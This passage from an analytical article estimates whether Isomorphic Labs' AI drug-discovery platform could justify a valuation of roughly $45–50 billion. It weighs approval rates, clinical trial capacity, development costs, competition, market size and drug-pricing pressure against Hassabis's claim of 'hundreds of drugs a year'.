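This is ambitious, but much less so than the "hundreds of drugs a year" that Hassabis described to Bloomberg, as Dina reported. If he meant 200 new programmes a year, the platform would be worth about $250 billion at full scale on the same assumptions, or about $150 billion today if it took five years to get there. An investor who thought this had slightly more than a one in four chance of happening, and that the platform would otherwise be worth nothing, could justify paying $42 billion for it.

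Isomorphic can also wait for evidence before it expands. WIPO criticises rNPV for following a single path to market. It recommends real options analysis for early-stage drugs because that method values the freedom to expand, delay or abandon a project as results come in. Isomorphic could start many more programmes if its first few phase 2 trials went well, or stop spending if they went badly. This freedom is worth most when the outcome is very uncertain and the first steps are cheap, which describes Isomorphic fairly well.

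Of these routes, therefore, only the platform argument gets close to $50 billion without unusual assumptions about each existing programme. It instead requires Isomorphic to repeat its success every year for decades.

### Limits on the platform

Limited trial capacity would rule out 200 approvals a year for the foreseeable future. At BIO's success rates, that many approvals would require about 2,500 drugs to enter phase 1 each year and about 4,200 new trials, even with a single trial per phase. Companies started 5,318 trials worldwide in 2024, two more than in 2019, according to Drug Store News' *IQVIA 2025 report sizes trends, new drug launches, other areas*. The IQVIA Institute expects the whole industry to produce only 70 to 80 new drugs a year over the next five years.

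Two hundred approvals a year would also cost about $100 billion at Sertkaya and colleagues' average of $515.8 million per drug, which includes the cost of failures. At Deloitte's average, they would cost more than $500 billion, nearly three times what large drugmakers spent on all their research in 2024.

Trial capacity is a much smaller obstacle to 200 new candidates a year. They would need about 330 trials a year, or 6 per cent of the 2024 total. The 33 programmes a year in the earlier calculation would need far fewer. But Isomorphic would still have to compete for patients and hospital staff. In Applied Clinical Trials, IQVIA's Brian O'Dwyer warns that investigators face more complex trials and more paperwork, often without extra capacity.

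Isomorphic might save some time by managing its trials better. Drugs waited an average of 17 months between trials in 2024, and three months longer in 2025. Eliminating the whole 20-month wait would raise the present value of a drug's later profits by about 19 per cent, which is much smaller than the gain from doubling the chance of approval.

Unknown biology is a more serious limit because it keeps the chance of approval low. If Isomorphic's drugs did better than others in phase 1 but no better in phase 2, each programme would have a 7.7 per cent chance of approval, and the company would have to start about 46 a year instead of 33. Dubach quotes Hassabis as saying that drug design will take "half a dozen more breakthroughs" on the scale of AlphaFold.

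Relying on one platform also concentrates risk, because many programmes could fail for the same reason if IsoDDE consistently misjudged how molecules behave in the body. This shared dependence would make both very good and very bad outcomes more likely for the company as a whole, but would not change the average value of a programme.

Competition could shorten the time over which Isomorphic keeps producing new drugs. In February, Dubach estimated that Isomorphic had 18 to 24 months to turn its technical lead into clinical evidence before others caught up. That period would end by early 2028, well before the first phase 2 results are likely. If the platform's advantage lasted ten years instead of indefinitely, Isomorphic would have to start about 51 programmes a year to be worth the same.

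Rivals can also reduce each drug's sales. Citeline (2026) counted 22,940 drugs in development worldwide at the start of the year. In every disease area Deloitte examined, three companies accounted for more than half of the projected value. A newcomer can break into such a market with a clearly better molecule, but if several companies can use AI to design good molecules for the same target, they will share the patients.

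The platform calculation assumes peak sales of $2 billion per drug, more than three times the average. If its drugs had average sales and a 10 per cent chance of approval, Isomorphic would have to start about 250 programmes a year and would get about 26 approvals, a third of the world's annual total. At average sales, "hundreds of drugs a year" is therefore close to the minimum needed to justify the valuation.

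Health systems might not be able to pay for that many drugs at current prices. The IQVIA Institute expects new brands from all companies to add $181 billion to annual spending in ten leading developed markets over five years. At 200 approvals a year, drugs with average sales would add about $600 billion in peak annual sales over the same length of time. That is almost as much as the United States spent on drugs in 2025, which Judi Health's *Inside the 2026 U.S. Medicine Use Trends Report with Michael Kleinrock* puts at $606 billion after discounts.

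The market could more easily absorb the three or four approvals a year that would support $45 billion. The global medicine market should reach about $2.6 trillion by 2030, according to IQVIA (2026), and the IQVIA Institute expects patent expiries to free up $220 billion over five years. Spending can also move quickly towards drugs that work unusually well. Obesity drugs' share of the forecast value of the late-stage pipeline that Deloitte tracks rose from 1 per cent in 2022 to about 25 per cent in 2025.

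Lower drug prices would still reduce the value of Isomorphic's programmes. US spending on drugs grew by more than 10 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, and politicians have responded with legislation and executive orders on prices. Development and manufacturing costs do not fall when prices do, so a price cut reduces profit by a larger percentage than sales. For a drug with a 10 per cent chance of approval and $2 billion in peak sales, a 20 per cent price cut could reduce the programme's present value by about half. Isomorphic would then need roughly twice as many programmes to support the same valuation.
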